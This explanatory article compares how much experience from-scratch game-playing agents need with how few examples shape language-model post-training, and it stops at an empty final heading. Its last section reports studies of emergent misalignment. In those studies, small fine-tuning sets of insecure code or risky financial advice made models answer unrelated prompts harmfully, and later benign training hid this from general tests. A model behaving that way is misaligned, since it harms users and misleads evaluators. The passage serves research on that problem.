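# How much data it takes to shape the behavior of reinforcement-learning agents without pretraining

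## What is being compared, and in what units

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. During the 2010s, researchers used this method to build agents that beat strong human players at Atari games, Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. Many of these agents trained from scratch, meaning that their neural networks began with random weights and had not learned from people or any other data beforehand.

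DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that DeepMind published in 2015, trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game it learned, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a critique of deep learning from cognitive science. That is more than five weeks of continuous play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which trained for 180 days on batches of one to three million decision points each. By contrast, a pretrained language model can learn a new style of answering, such as a terser or more polite one, from a few thousand examples.

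Judging by the ratio of the two figures, DQN seems to need tens of thousands of times as much data as the language model. Some of that gap may come from the model's prior, meaning what it favored before the new training began, and some may come from the task, the algorithm or the reward. Some of it also arises because the two figures count different things.

### Policies, rewards and episodes

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable weights, and it outputs a probability for each available action. The agent samples its action from those probabilities, so it does not always do the same thing in the same situation, and training depends on that variety.

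Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame. Berner and colleagues call each of those frames a timestep. A 45-minute game lasts about 20,000 timesteps. An episode is one game from start to finish. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, which means a whole game for OpenAI Five and a whole written answer for a language model.

The reward is a number the agent receives during play or at the end. The algorithm trains the agent to maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In Atari the reward is usually the change in the game's score. The OpenAI team wanted its agent to win matches, but trained it on a hand-written reward that also covered other events, such as deaths and the gathering of resources. In each round of training, the agent plays, the algorithm works out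 which actions turned out better than expected, and it adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely.

This loop can only strengthen behavior that has already occurred. If a reward requires pressing the correct one of four buttons ten times in a row, random play will find it about once in a million attempts. Real games can be harder. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists several Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent may need hundreds of actions before its first positive reward.

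### Pretraining and post-training

A language model starts with pretraining. Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Pretraining uses no reward or trial and error, since the text already contains the right answer. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and many styles of writing.

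The result is a base model, which is already a policy in the sense above, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. So before any further training, it already assigns some probability to a courteous reply, a rude one, a correct proof and gibberish. A network with random weights almost always produces gibberish.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. It usually takes one or more of these forms:

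- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues next-token training on a small, chosen set of demonstrations, typically requests paired with good answers. The model makes no attempts of its own.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** uses judgments. The model writes answers, people pick the better of two, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the predicted reward.
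- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** uses an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Nobody judges the individual answers, though somebody had to collect the problems.

The reward model needs a closer look, because it is the device that separates human effort from practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up on Atari games and simulated robots, with agents that started from random weights. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to each moment of a clip; write R(A) and R(B) for the totals. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is

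P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If the reward model scores one clip one unit higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The model can then score millions of timesteps that no person watches. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

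### Walking and limping

The policy of a simulated legged robot sets the force at each joint many times a second. An agent learning to walk from scratch begins with random forces, so the robot twitches and falls over. Training has to build balance, then stepping, then steady forward motion from movements that first happen by chance. When a robot that already walks well is trained to limp, one leg bears weight for less time and the stride becomes uneven, but balance and coordination carry over nearly intact.

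Competence is the ability to do a task at all, such as walking. Behavior shaping determines which of its possible behaviors a system actually produces, as when a walker is trained to limp. Training a language model on a few thousand examples to make it terser is behavior shaping, because the base model could already write terse sentences. DQN's 200 million frames of training mostly built competence.

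Christiano and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the limp. They trained the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, to move forward while standing on one leg, which took 800 human comparisons and less than an hour. But their agent had no existing gait to modify, so it learned to move forward and to do so on one leg at the same time. The 800 comparisons cover both, and there is no separate figure for the one-legged style alone.

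Competence and shaping are not always easy to separate. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* lists alternative goals for Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes. These include getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, and finishing each level at the last possible moment. Anyone who can play the game can also die quickly, but finishing at the last moment takes finer timing than ordinary play, so it is partly a new skill.

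A person can switch between these goals on request, but DQN cannot, because its network estimates, for every screen, the future score that each action will bring. If the goal changes, those estimates are wrong, even where the visual features underneath them remain useful. Reshaping a competent agent may therefore still take a lot of data. How much retraining it needs has to be measured, and may depend heavily on how the agent stores what it has learned.

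### Experience, feedback and prior data

Training uses three kinds of input, and much of the confusion comes from treating an amount of one as an amount of another. *Experience* is the agent's own interaction with its environment, measured in timesteps or rollouts. *Feedback* is the labels, demonstrations, or reward-function code that people supply to specify good behavior. *Prior data* is whatever the network learned from earlier, such as pretraining tokens or recordings of human games.

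Christiano and colleagues also trained an agent in the racing game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. This took roughly 1,300 human comparisons and 4 million frames of play. Both "1,300 examples" and "4 million frames" accurately describe the run, but the numbers differ by a factor of about 3,000. The study's hired raters averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 1,300 comparisons would take one to two hours.

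| Training run | Experience | Feedback | Prior data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 50 million decisions | the game's own score | none |
| Enduro agent of Christiano and colleagues | 4 million frames | about 1,300 comparisons | none |
| OpenAI Five | 1 to 3 million timesteps per batch, for 180 days | a hand-written reward function | none |
| Language model, supervised fine-tuning for manner | none | a few thousand demonstrations | the pretraining text |

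"A few thousand examples" is an amount of feedback, while "billions of frames" is an amount of experience. DQN used no human labels, and supervised fine-tuning uses no experience, so DQN appears to need no data if only feedback is counted, and fine-tuning appears to need none if only experience is counted.

Reward code is the hardest item to quantify. Berner and colleagues wrote their reward function at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with Dota 2, and made only minor changes later. They also scripted some of the play by hand, including the order in which heroes buy items. The last column lists "none" for OpenAI Five because this code counts as zero labels, but the code contains a good deal of human knowledge about what matters in the game.

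Language models trained with reinforcement learning have entries in every column, and the choice of unit matters just as much for them. A hypothetical run on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each and 1,000 tokens per attempt, uses 10,000 examples, 160,000 rollouts, or 160 million individual decisions, depending on the unit. The last figure is about three times DQN's total for one game.

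### From decisions to days of play

DQN chose an action on every fourth frame, and the game repeated that action for the frames in between. The Atari emulator runs at 60 frames a second. The conversion goes as follows:

- 50 million decisions × 4 frames = 200 million frames
- 200 million frames ÷ 60 = about 3.33 million seconds
- 3.33 million seconds = about 926 hours, or 38.6 days

Published conversions agree up to rounding. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* gives the total as about 924 hours, and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), a paper on making Atari agents learn from fewer frames, gives it as 38.5 days.

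Most mistakes come from the word "frame". *Go-Explore* (2019), which presents a method for Atari games with rare rewards, separates *game frames*, which the emulator produces, from *training frames*, on which the agent acts. It warns that readers sometimes cannot tell which a published count refers to. *Learning to Play* (2026) still gives DQN's training as 50 million frames. That is the correct number of training frames, but a reader who divides it by 60 game frames per second gets less than ten days of play, a quarter of the true figure.

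The skip is not always four. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which set out a common protocol for testing Atari agents, used five. So did *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), where a run of 50 million frames means 10 million decisions and 2.5 million network updates. So "50 million frames" can mean either 50 million decisions or 10 million. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), the skip varies during play because the agent saves computation by skipping extra frames. That agent and an ordinary DQN each made 40 million decisions, but the emulator produced more frames for the agent that skipped extra ones.

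The number of updates is another separate measure, because a count of fresh experience doesn't show how many times the agent learns from each piece. Each update in the 2018 experiments drew 32 stored moments from memory, so 2.5 million updates made 80 million draws from 10 million decisions, using each moment about eight times. OpenAI Five used each piece of experience roughly once, since its developers found that even two or three uses slowed learning by about half.

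Training time is no substitute, because it depends on the hardware. DQN took 9.5 days to train on one game, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021). A later implementation in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) got through the same 200 million frames in nine hours on a single graphics card. The experience had not shrunk at all. (The first of these papers also prints DQN's play time as 38.6 hours where it should have days, which shows how easily the units slip.)

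A reported total may cover more than one agent. DQN trained a new network for each of 49 games, using 9.8 billion frames in total, or about 5.2 years of play. That is 200 million frames per network, so "billions of frames" describes the whole project but not any single agent. Units can also vary within a paper. The Dota 2 paper gives its batch size as about 2 million frames in the abstract but uses timesteps in the body, and each timestep contains five decisions, one for each hero on the team.

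### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the prior, a comparison would have to keep the task the same. Learning Frostbite from pixels and learning to answer politely differ in so many ways that a difference in how much data they take could have many other causes. Even two learners playing the same game may not be doing the same task. A reviewer quoted in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* objected that people and DQN are better seen as solving different problems, because people have already learned so much before they start playing.

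Starting competence matters as much, and there are two reasonable baselines. Comparing a pretrained model with a random network measures everything pretraining supplies, including competence. Comparing it with an agent that has already mastered its task by reinforcement learning tests only whether broad pretraining makes an already capable system easier to redirect. The puzzle about a few thousand examples mostly concerns the second comparison, while the famous game totals are relevant to the first.

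The reward has to match too, since a better reward can reduce the data an agent needs even if its prior stays the same. Frostbite gives points for every active floe the player reaches. Without those points, an agent would have to complete an igloo by accident before it learned anything. Christiano and colleagues found that a simulated four-legged robot learned clearly better from human comparisons than from synthetic ones computed from the task's true reward, apparently because they had asked the raters to favor clips of the robot standing upright.

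The unit comes last and is the easiest to get right. A study should report experience, feedback and prior data separately, and state the frame skip. A fair test of teaching a robot to limp would use two robots that walk equally well, one with broad pretraining and one without. The same raters would judge both, and the experimenters would count comparisons and timesteps separately until each robot limped.

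## Experience used by Atari, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft agents

Atari agents are relatively easy to compare because little besides the algorithm differs between them. From 2015 on, researchers trained successive agents on the same games, starting from random weights and using the game's own score as the main reward. The amount of play an agent needed to match a person ranged from decades to a couple of hours. Results in chess, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft are harder to compare because each comes from a large project with its own game, reward and hardware.

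| System | Year | Human data used | Experience | Equivalent play time | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, each game | 2015 | none | 200 million frames | about 39 days | human level on many Atari games |
| Agent57, slowest game | 2020 | none | 78 billion frames | about 41 years | above the human benchmark on all 57 games |
| MEME, slowest game | 2022 | none | 390 million frames | about 75 days | above the human benchmark on all 57 games |
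| EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2, each game | 2021, 2024 | none | 400,000 frames | about 2 hours | above the human benchmark on average over 26 games |
| AlphaZero, chess | 2017 | none | 44 million games | about 12,000 years at ten games a day | beat the champion program Stockfish |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | none, apart from its reward code and scripts | about 10 trillion timesteps, or 500 million games | 45,000 years | beat the Dota 2 world champions |
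| AlphaStar, each agent | 2019 | 971,000 replays | about 95 billion steps, or 60 million games | about 1,100 years | above 99.8% of ranked players |

Entries with "about" are conversions or estimates from the published figures.

### Atari from 78 billion frames to 390 million

The human benchmark is the average score of a professional player. To put all games on one scale, researchers compute

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random),

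which makes random play 0% and the professional 100%. Agent57 was the first agent to pass 100% on all 57 games in the standard set. On 51 of them it got there within 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play. The other six, which included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, took longer, and the last of them, Skiing, took 78 billion. The famous total is therefore the cost of a single game.

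In Skiing, the player skis downhill through gates. Each missed gate adds five seconds, but the agent receives no reward until the end of the run. To connect an early mistake with the final time, it has to value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, which means setting the discount γ very close to 1. Each estimate of future reward then includes the randomness of an entire run, so averaging out the noise takes many runs. Badia and colleagues found that an older agent could also pass the human score on Skiing with γ fixed at 0.9999, but the same setting made it unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 avoids that compromise by training 32 policies with different discounts. The policies also differ in how much weight they give to an internally generated reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A controller learns which policy should play next.

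*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) started from Agent57 and cut the total to 390 million frames. The factor of 200 in the title comes from comparing each agent's slowest game. On individual games, the reduction ranges from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. Skiing now takes about 108 million frames and is no longer the slowest game.

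Most of the changes in their agent, MEME, let it learn more from each stretch of play. The most important one speeds up how a reward changes the agent's estimates of future score at earlier moments. Like DQN, agents of this family train the estimate for each moment largely to match the next reward plus the estimate for the following moment, so the effect of a rare reward reaches earlier estimates one step at a time. DQN and Agent57 take the later estimate from an old copy of the network, which they refresh only periodically, because a target that changes with every update tends to make learning unstable. But using the old copy also slows learning. MEME takes the later estimate from the current network instead. To stay stable, it skips any update that would push an estimate further from the old copy's estimate once the two differ by more than a set margin.

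MEME also learns from a longer part of each recorded stretch of play. What happened after an action is useful evidence only while the later actions are ones the current policy might choose. Agent57's rule tended to cut the record off too early, while MEME's rule accepts actions whose estimated value is close to the highest. Agent57 also used each stretch to train only the policy that produced it, whereas MEME trains all 32 policies on it and replays each sample about six times.

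The remaining changes are a deeper network, a scaling rule that keeps policies with large rewards from dominating the others, and a separate policy output that smooths sudden switches in the preferred action. Kapturowski and colleagues removed the changes one at a time on eight games. Going back to the old copy of the network reduced performance the most, and removing the scaling rule reduced it the least.

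None of this gives the network any knowledge of a game before it starts to play, so the saving is due to the algorithm alone. However, the team tuned MEME's settings on those same eight games, which include Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing, and the 390 million frames exclude the play used for tuning.

The saving also depends on the performance target. After 1 billion frames, MEME's median score was 1,185% of the human level. Agent57 reached 1,933% after 90 billion frames, and MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game, reached 2,041% after 20 billion. But even after 20 billion frames, MuZero passed the human benchmark on only 51 games. After 200 million frames, the number DQN used, MEME passed it on 54 games and MuZero on 49.

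### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, on each of 26 games. That is one five-hundredth of the experience DQN used, and *Optimistic World Models* (2026) estimates it at roughly two hours of play. The human players whose scores serve as the reference had a similar amount of practice, according to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026).

EfficientZero reached superhuman performance within this budget in 2021. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to simulated robots and improved its use of old data. Both versions learn a model of the environment and plan inside it. One network turns the screen into a compact internal state, and another predicts the next state and the reward from that state and an action. Two further outputs are a policy and an estimate of future score.

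During training, the algorithm compares the predicted next state with the state it computes from the actual next screen, so the network learns from every step of play, even when the score does not change. Before each move, the agent samples several actions, simulates them in its model and discards the weaker ones in rounds. It then trains its policy toward the result of this search, so it learns from simulated play as well as from the game.

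Old experience normally becomes less useful as the agent improves, because the rewards that followed a stored moment reflect the weaker policy that produced them. EfficientZero V2 therefore searches again from stored moments with its current model and policy, and trains on the new estimates. It outperformed DreamerV3, another agent that learns a model, on 50 of 66 tasks in Atari and simulated control, with budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 interactions.

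Learning from so little experience takes more computation per frame. The agent in *Mixture-of-World Models* took about three and a half hours to train on each game's 400,000 frames, which is longer than it takes to play them. The fast DQN implementation mentioned earlier processed 200 million frames in nine hours. The hardware differs, but the newer agent spent roughly 200 times as long on each frame.

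Average scores on this benchmark need care. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports 110.4% of the human level for a single network that plays all the games, and 114.2% for STORM, an earlier agent that its developers re-ran. An average above 100% does not mean that the agent beats a person at most games. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces an agent of that name, lists scores for five agents after 100,000 decisions. For seven of the games, the best of those five scores compares as follows with the random and human reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026):

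| Game | Random | Human | Best of five agents | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 695 | 91% |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 398 | 52% |
| Chopper Command | 811.0 | 7,387.8 | 2,222 | 21% |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,183 | 14% |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 1,320 | 13% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 223 | 13% |

These seven scores average 127%, but Boxing accounts for nearly all of that average, and the other six fall short of the human level. The newest agents have not closed these gaps. MeanQ-BBF, from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), averaged about 1,205 points on Alien and 292 on Amidar over five runs, roughly 14% and 17% of the human level.

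Kapturowski and colleagues also argue that such a small budget encourages researchers to work on games where exploration is easy, and that it probably rules out meaningful learning on games where exploration is hard. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing are not among the 26 games. Two hours is enough for an agent without a prior to match a person at some Atari games, but others still take months of play with the best general method in the table.

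### Chess and Go

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. A separate copy learned each game, starting with the rules and a network with random weights. The only rewards were +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

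Such a sparse reward might seem to demand enormous amounts of play, but AlphaZero gets a second source of instruction from search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result. Before moving, the program explores many continuations, favoring moves that look promising and that it has tried less often. This produces an improved set of move probabilities, π. After the game, training minimizes

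(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights,

where z is the actual result. The first term trains the estimate of who will win, and the second trains the network to choose the moves that the search preferred. So the network has a target for every move of the game, as well as one for the final result.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training and 300,000 updates. After all 700,000 updates, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), which cites the AlphaZero paper, reports about 20 million self-play games after four hours and 44 million after nine.

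These counts are consistent with the training settings. Each update used 4,096 positions, so the full run sampled about 2.9 billion positions. If a chess game lasts about 80 moves, the figure Berner and colleagues use, 44 million games contain about 3.5 billion positions. AlphaZero therefore trained on each position slightly less than once on average.

If a Go game lasts about 150 moves, the same number of updates would imply roughly 20 million games. AlphaZero took eight hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that also learned Go by self-play, eventually trained for about 100 times as long. It also got more from each game, because a Go position remains valid when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn every position into eight training examples. AlphaZero didn't do this because chess and shogi lack the symmetry.

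The number of games played doesn't include AlphaZero's search. Before each self-play move, AlphaZero examined many positions that never appeared on the board, which it could do only because it had the exact rules. Those positions count as computation here. Counting them as experience would make the total far larger.

### Ten trillion timesteps of Dota 2

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The matches used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

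Berner and colleagues report that training took about 770 petaflop/s-days up to the match with OG. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second for a day. The 770 figure measures computation, not how much Dota the agent played, and it covers only the updates to the network. Running the games and choosing the actions required about twice that much computation in addition.

OpenAI's announcement after the match gives the play as about 45,000 years. That can be turned into timesteps and checked against the training records:

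- **From play time:** 45,000 years is 1.42 trillion seconds. At 7.5 timesteps a second, this makes 10.7 trillion timesteps.
- **From the pace of training:** 180 days is 15.6 million seconds. One batch of about 2 million timesteps every 2 seconds makes 15.6 trillion.
- **From the log of updates:** by 5 April 2019 the run had completed 220,076 iterations of 32 updates each, or 7.04 million updates. With batches of 1 to 3.1 million timesteps, this makes 7 to 22 trillion.

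The first figure counts the timesteps that the games produced, while the last two count the timesteps used in training. The figures are comparable because OpenAI Five trained on each timestep about once. About 10 trillion timesteps is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate.

At roughly 20,000 timesteps a game, 10.7 trillion timesteps is about 530 million games. The total would reach a billion only if training had used the largest batch size throughout.

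The totals can also be confusing because the five heroes can be counted together or separately. In 2018 OpenAI said the agent played 180 years of games a day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) added that this becomes 900 years if each of the five bots is counted separately. The 45,000 years average 250 years per day of training, which fits the count by game. Counting each hero separately would give 225,000 years and more than 50 trillion decisions.

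The 10 trillion figure is also more than this method needed. The developers kept changing the game version, the network and the settings during training, and a later run from scratch with the final setup surpassed OpenAI Five using about a fifth of the computation.

### AlphaStar and its human replays

AlphaStar was pretrained on human games, so it is not a from-scratch case, even though it often appears beside OpenAI Five as an example of how much data reinforcement learning needs. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained its network to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. This imitation stage alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players.

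AlphaStar continued to rely on human data throughout reinforcement learning. It was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy, and its main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following build orders taken from human games. The developers call this use of human data critical. StarCraft offers about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and an agent that explores at random is very unlikely to discover strategies found in the human replays, such as building an air force and using it well over thousands of steps.

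Reinforcement learning lasted 44 days and took AlphaStar from above 84% of players to above 99.8%. Twelve agents trained at once, each drawing on 16,000 simultaneous matches. The play time of each agent follows from its processing rate:

- 50,000 steps a second for 44 days = 190 billion steps
- 190 billion ÷ 2, because training used each step twice = 95 billion fresh steps
- 95 billion × 0.37 seconds, the average gap between observations = about 1,100 years

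That is about 60 million games per agent, at about ten minutes a game. The estimate assumes that the processing rate stayed the same throughout the run, so it could be fairly far off. As a check, 16,000 matches running at normal speed for 44 days would produce about 1,900 years of play.

By the same measure, the 971,000 replays hold only about 18 years of play. AlphaStar got most of the way up the human rankings by imitating those replays, then used far more practice to climb further. The second stage was harder because the top few percent of players are much stronger than the rest, so the ratio doesn't show how much more play practice needs than imitation for the same improvement.

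### Why the totals are so large

Much of the difference between these totals comes from the length of the games. OpenAI Five used about 3,000 times as many timesteps as AlphaZero used chess moves, but it played only about 12 times as many games. A Dota 2 game lasts 20,000 timesteps and a chess game about 80 moves, which accounts for the remaining factor of 250.

Long games also make it harder to tell which actions led to a result, especially if rewards are rare. In Dota 2, an agent may have to carry out a plan for several minutes, or thousands of timesteps, before it succeeds. Berner and colleagues found that hand-written rewards for intermediate events were important for training OpenAI Five successfully. AlphaStar's reward for winning came only at the end of the match, but human games provided some of the guidance that OpenAI Five got from intermediate rewards. Agent57 trained on Skiing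 without human games or hand-written intermediate rewards.

In self-play the opponent changes along with the agent, so a strategy that used to win may stop working. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent may also cycle through the three without getting any stronger. To counter this, OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions of itself, and AlphaStar's developers built a league of past and present opponents. Nine of the league's twelve training agents existed mainly to find weaknesses in the others, so about three quarters of its play went into producing opponents. Self-play does have the advantage that it keeps supplying opponents of about the right strength.

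OpenAI Five also discarded its experience almost immediately, because its training method works best on games that the current policy has just played. Training on data only about eight versions old, or a few minutes, slowed learning considerably, and small-scale tests suggested that using each sample eight times might keep the agent from ever becoming competent. DQN and its successors can learn from older play, so some of the gap between the Atari and Dota 2 totals comes from the choice of method.

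Finally, simulated play was easy enough to generate that developers could use more of it to save time. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialized processors, which works out to more than 1,300 chess games a second. OpenAI ran Dota 2 on as many as 172,800 processor cores. In one early-training comparison, Berner and colleagues increased the batch size eightfold and reached the same skill in about two fifths of the updates. Each update used eight times as much data, so the faster run consumed roughly three times as much experience. This tradeoff suited a team with a deadline and a simulator, but it would not have suited one training a physical robot. OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that such amounts of experience can be impractical outside a simulation.

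## Examples, rollouts and tokens used in language-model post-training

Published figures for language-model post-training look tiny next to OpenAI Five's ten trillion timesteps. Researchers have trained one model to respond like an assistant using 1,000 demonstrations, and doubled another's score on a mathematics test by training it on a single problem. These figures count only the feedback, and exclude the second model's two million attempts at the problem and the more than a trillion tokens of text that both models had already learned from.

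### InstructGPT and LIMA

InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's base model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three stages of training. A team of about 40 contractors supplied 12,725 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts to train the reward model. The last stage trained the model on 31,144 prompts without further human labels.

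These totals all count prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model had between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs to learn from. In the practice stage, the model generated 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt. To keep it from getting worse at standard language tests, the developers also mixed in eight pieces of pretraining text for every practice answer, or about 2 million pieces. The answers in the 12,725 demonstrations were short, totaling only about half a million tokens.

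The practice stage also discouraged large changes. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm maximized

r(x, y) − 0.02 · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The second term lowers the reward for an answer that has become much more probable than it was after the demonstrations. Training of this sort favors adjusting the odds among answers the model already gives.

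In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used neither rankings nor reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The version they kept was trained on the full set five to ten times, for a total of a few hundred weight updates.

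Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. Those results also reflect differences between the base models. To compare models with the same base, the team trained its own version of Alpaca from LLaMA 65B, which LIMA also used, on 52,000 examples. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA despite its much smaller training set.

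The choice of examples seems to explain that result. Using a smaller LLaMA model, Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with 2,000 unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the average helpfulness score, as judged by ChatGPT, by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, but adding more examples of the same sort might not.

The team drew from these results what it called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training it to be a good assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. LIMA's conversations fit this well. The model could already hold a coherent exchange over several turns without having seen an example of one, and 30 sample dialogues greatly improved this ability.

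Thirteen training examples were enough to make LIMA refuse harmful requests often, but not reliably. The examples paired harmful or hostile requests with answers that declined some or all of what was asked. After training, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It tended to miss requests whose malicious intent was implicit.

### How superficial the change is

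Whether people like an answer depends a good deal on its manner, so LIMA's main test was favorable to the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) looked instead at whether answers were correct, on tasks that included mathematics and questions requiring several facts. Improvements in style and formatting leveled off after about 100 examples. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power law,

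performance ∝ D^(1/b),

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor, so each further gain costs more examples than the last. (The law has to break down eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.) Most of the later improvement came from better reasoning. The same work also found that training a model to reason can help it use facts from after its pretraining ended, which is hard to square with the idea that post-training only selects a format.

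The disagreement arises partly because "superficial" has no agreed measure. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring it by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to a particular model. The program can contain examples, changes to the weights or instructions for using the model. If a short program is enough, the model already had most of what the task requires.

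On mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models well. LIMA's training text takes up about three megabytes, at roughly four bytes a token, so the size of a training set can greatly overstate how much information a change requires. But the results also give post-training a larger role than the original hypothesis did. In checkpoints from different points in training, pretrained models could already perform strongly, but often only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, programs of less than a kilobyte were enough.

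### Six thousand examples of insecure code

A small training set can also change behavior far beyond what it demonstrates. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and again in *Nature* in 2026, that models fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rate of harmful answers as about 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

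*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad change did not appear in the controls, where models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. So neither the fine-tuning nor the flawed code was enough by itself. The change apparently depended on examples showing the kind of assistant that would hand over insecure code without a good reason.

Other data produces the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. That model came from a different company and its training data covered a different subject, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset.

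The prior learned in pretraining is the natural explanation for why so few examples have such broad effects. Researchers induced misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model with nine very small additions to the weights, then found a single direction in the network's internal activity that accounted for it. According to the survey that gives the GPT-4o rate, adding this direction to the original model made up to half its answers misaligned, and removing it from the altered model eliminated the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes the same group's argument that training produces the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. Pretraining text contains many careless and malicious characters, and a model that has learned to write them can shift toward one with a small adjustment.

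A few thousand examples seem to have a strong but imprecise effect on a language model's behavior, because the model's prior largely determines how the examples generalize. This effect can also be hard to detect. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments in which mixing in ordinary data, or following up with benign fine-tuning, hid misalignment from general tests, though it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training.

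### A thousand worked solutions

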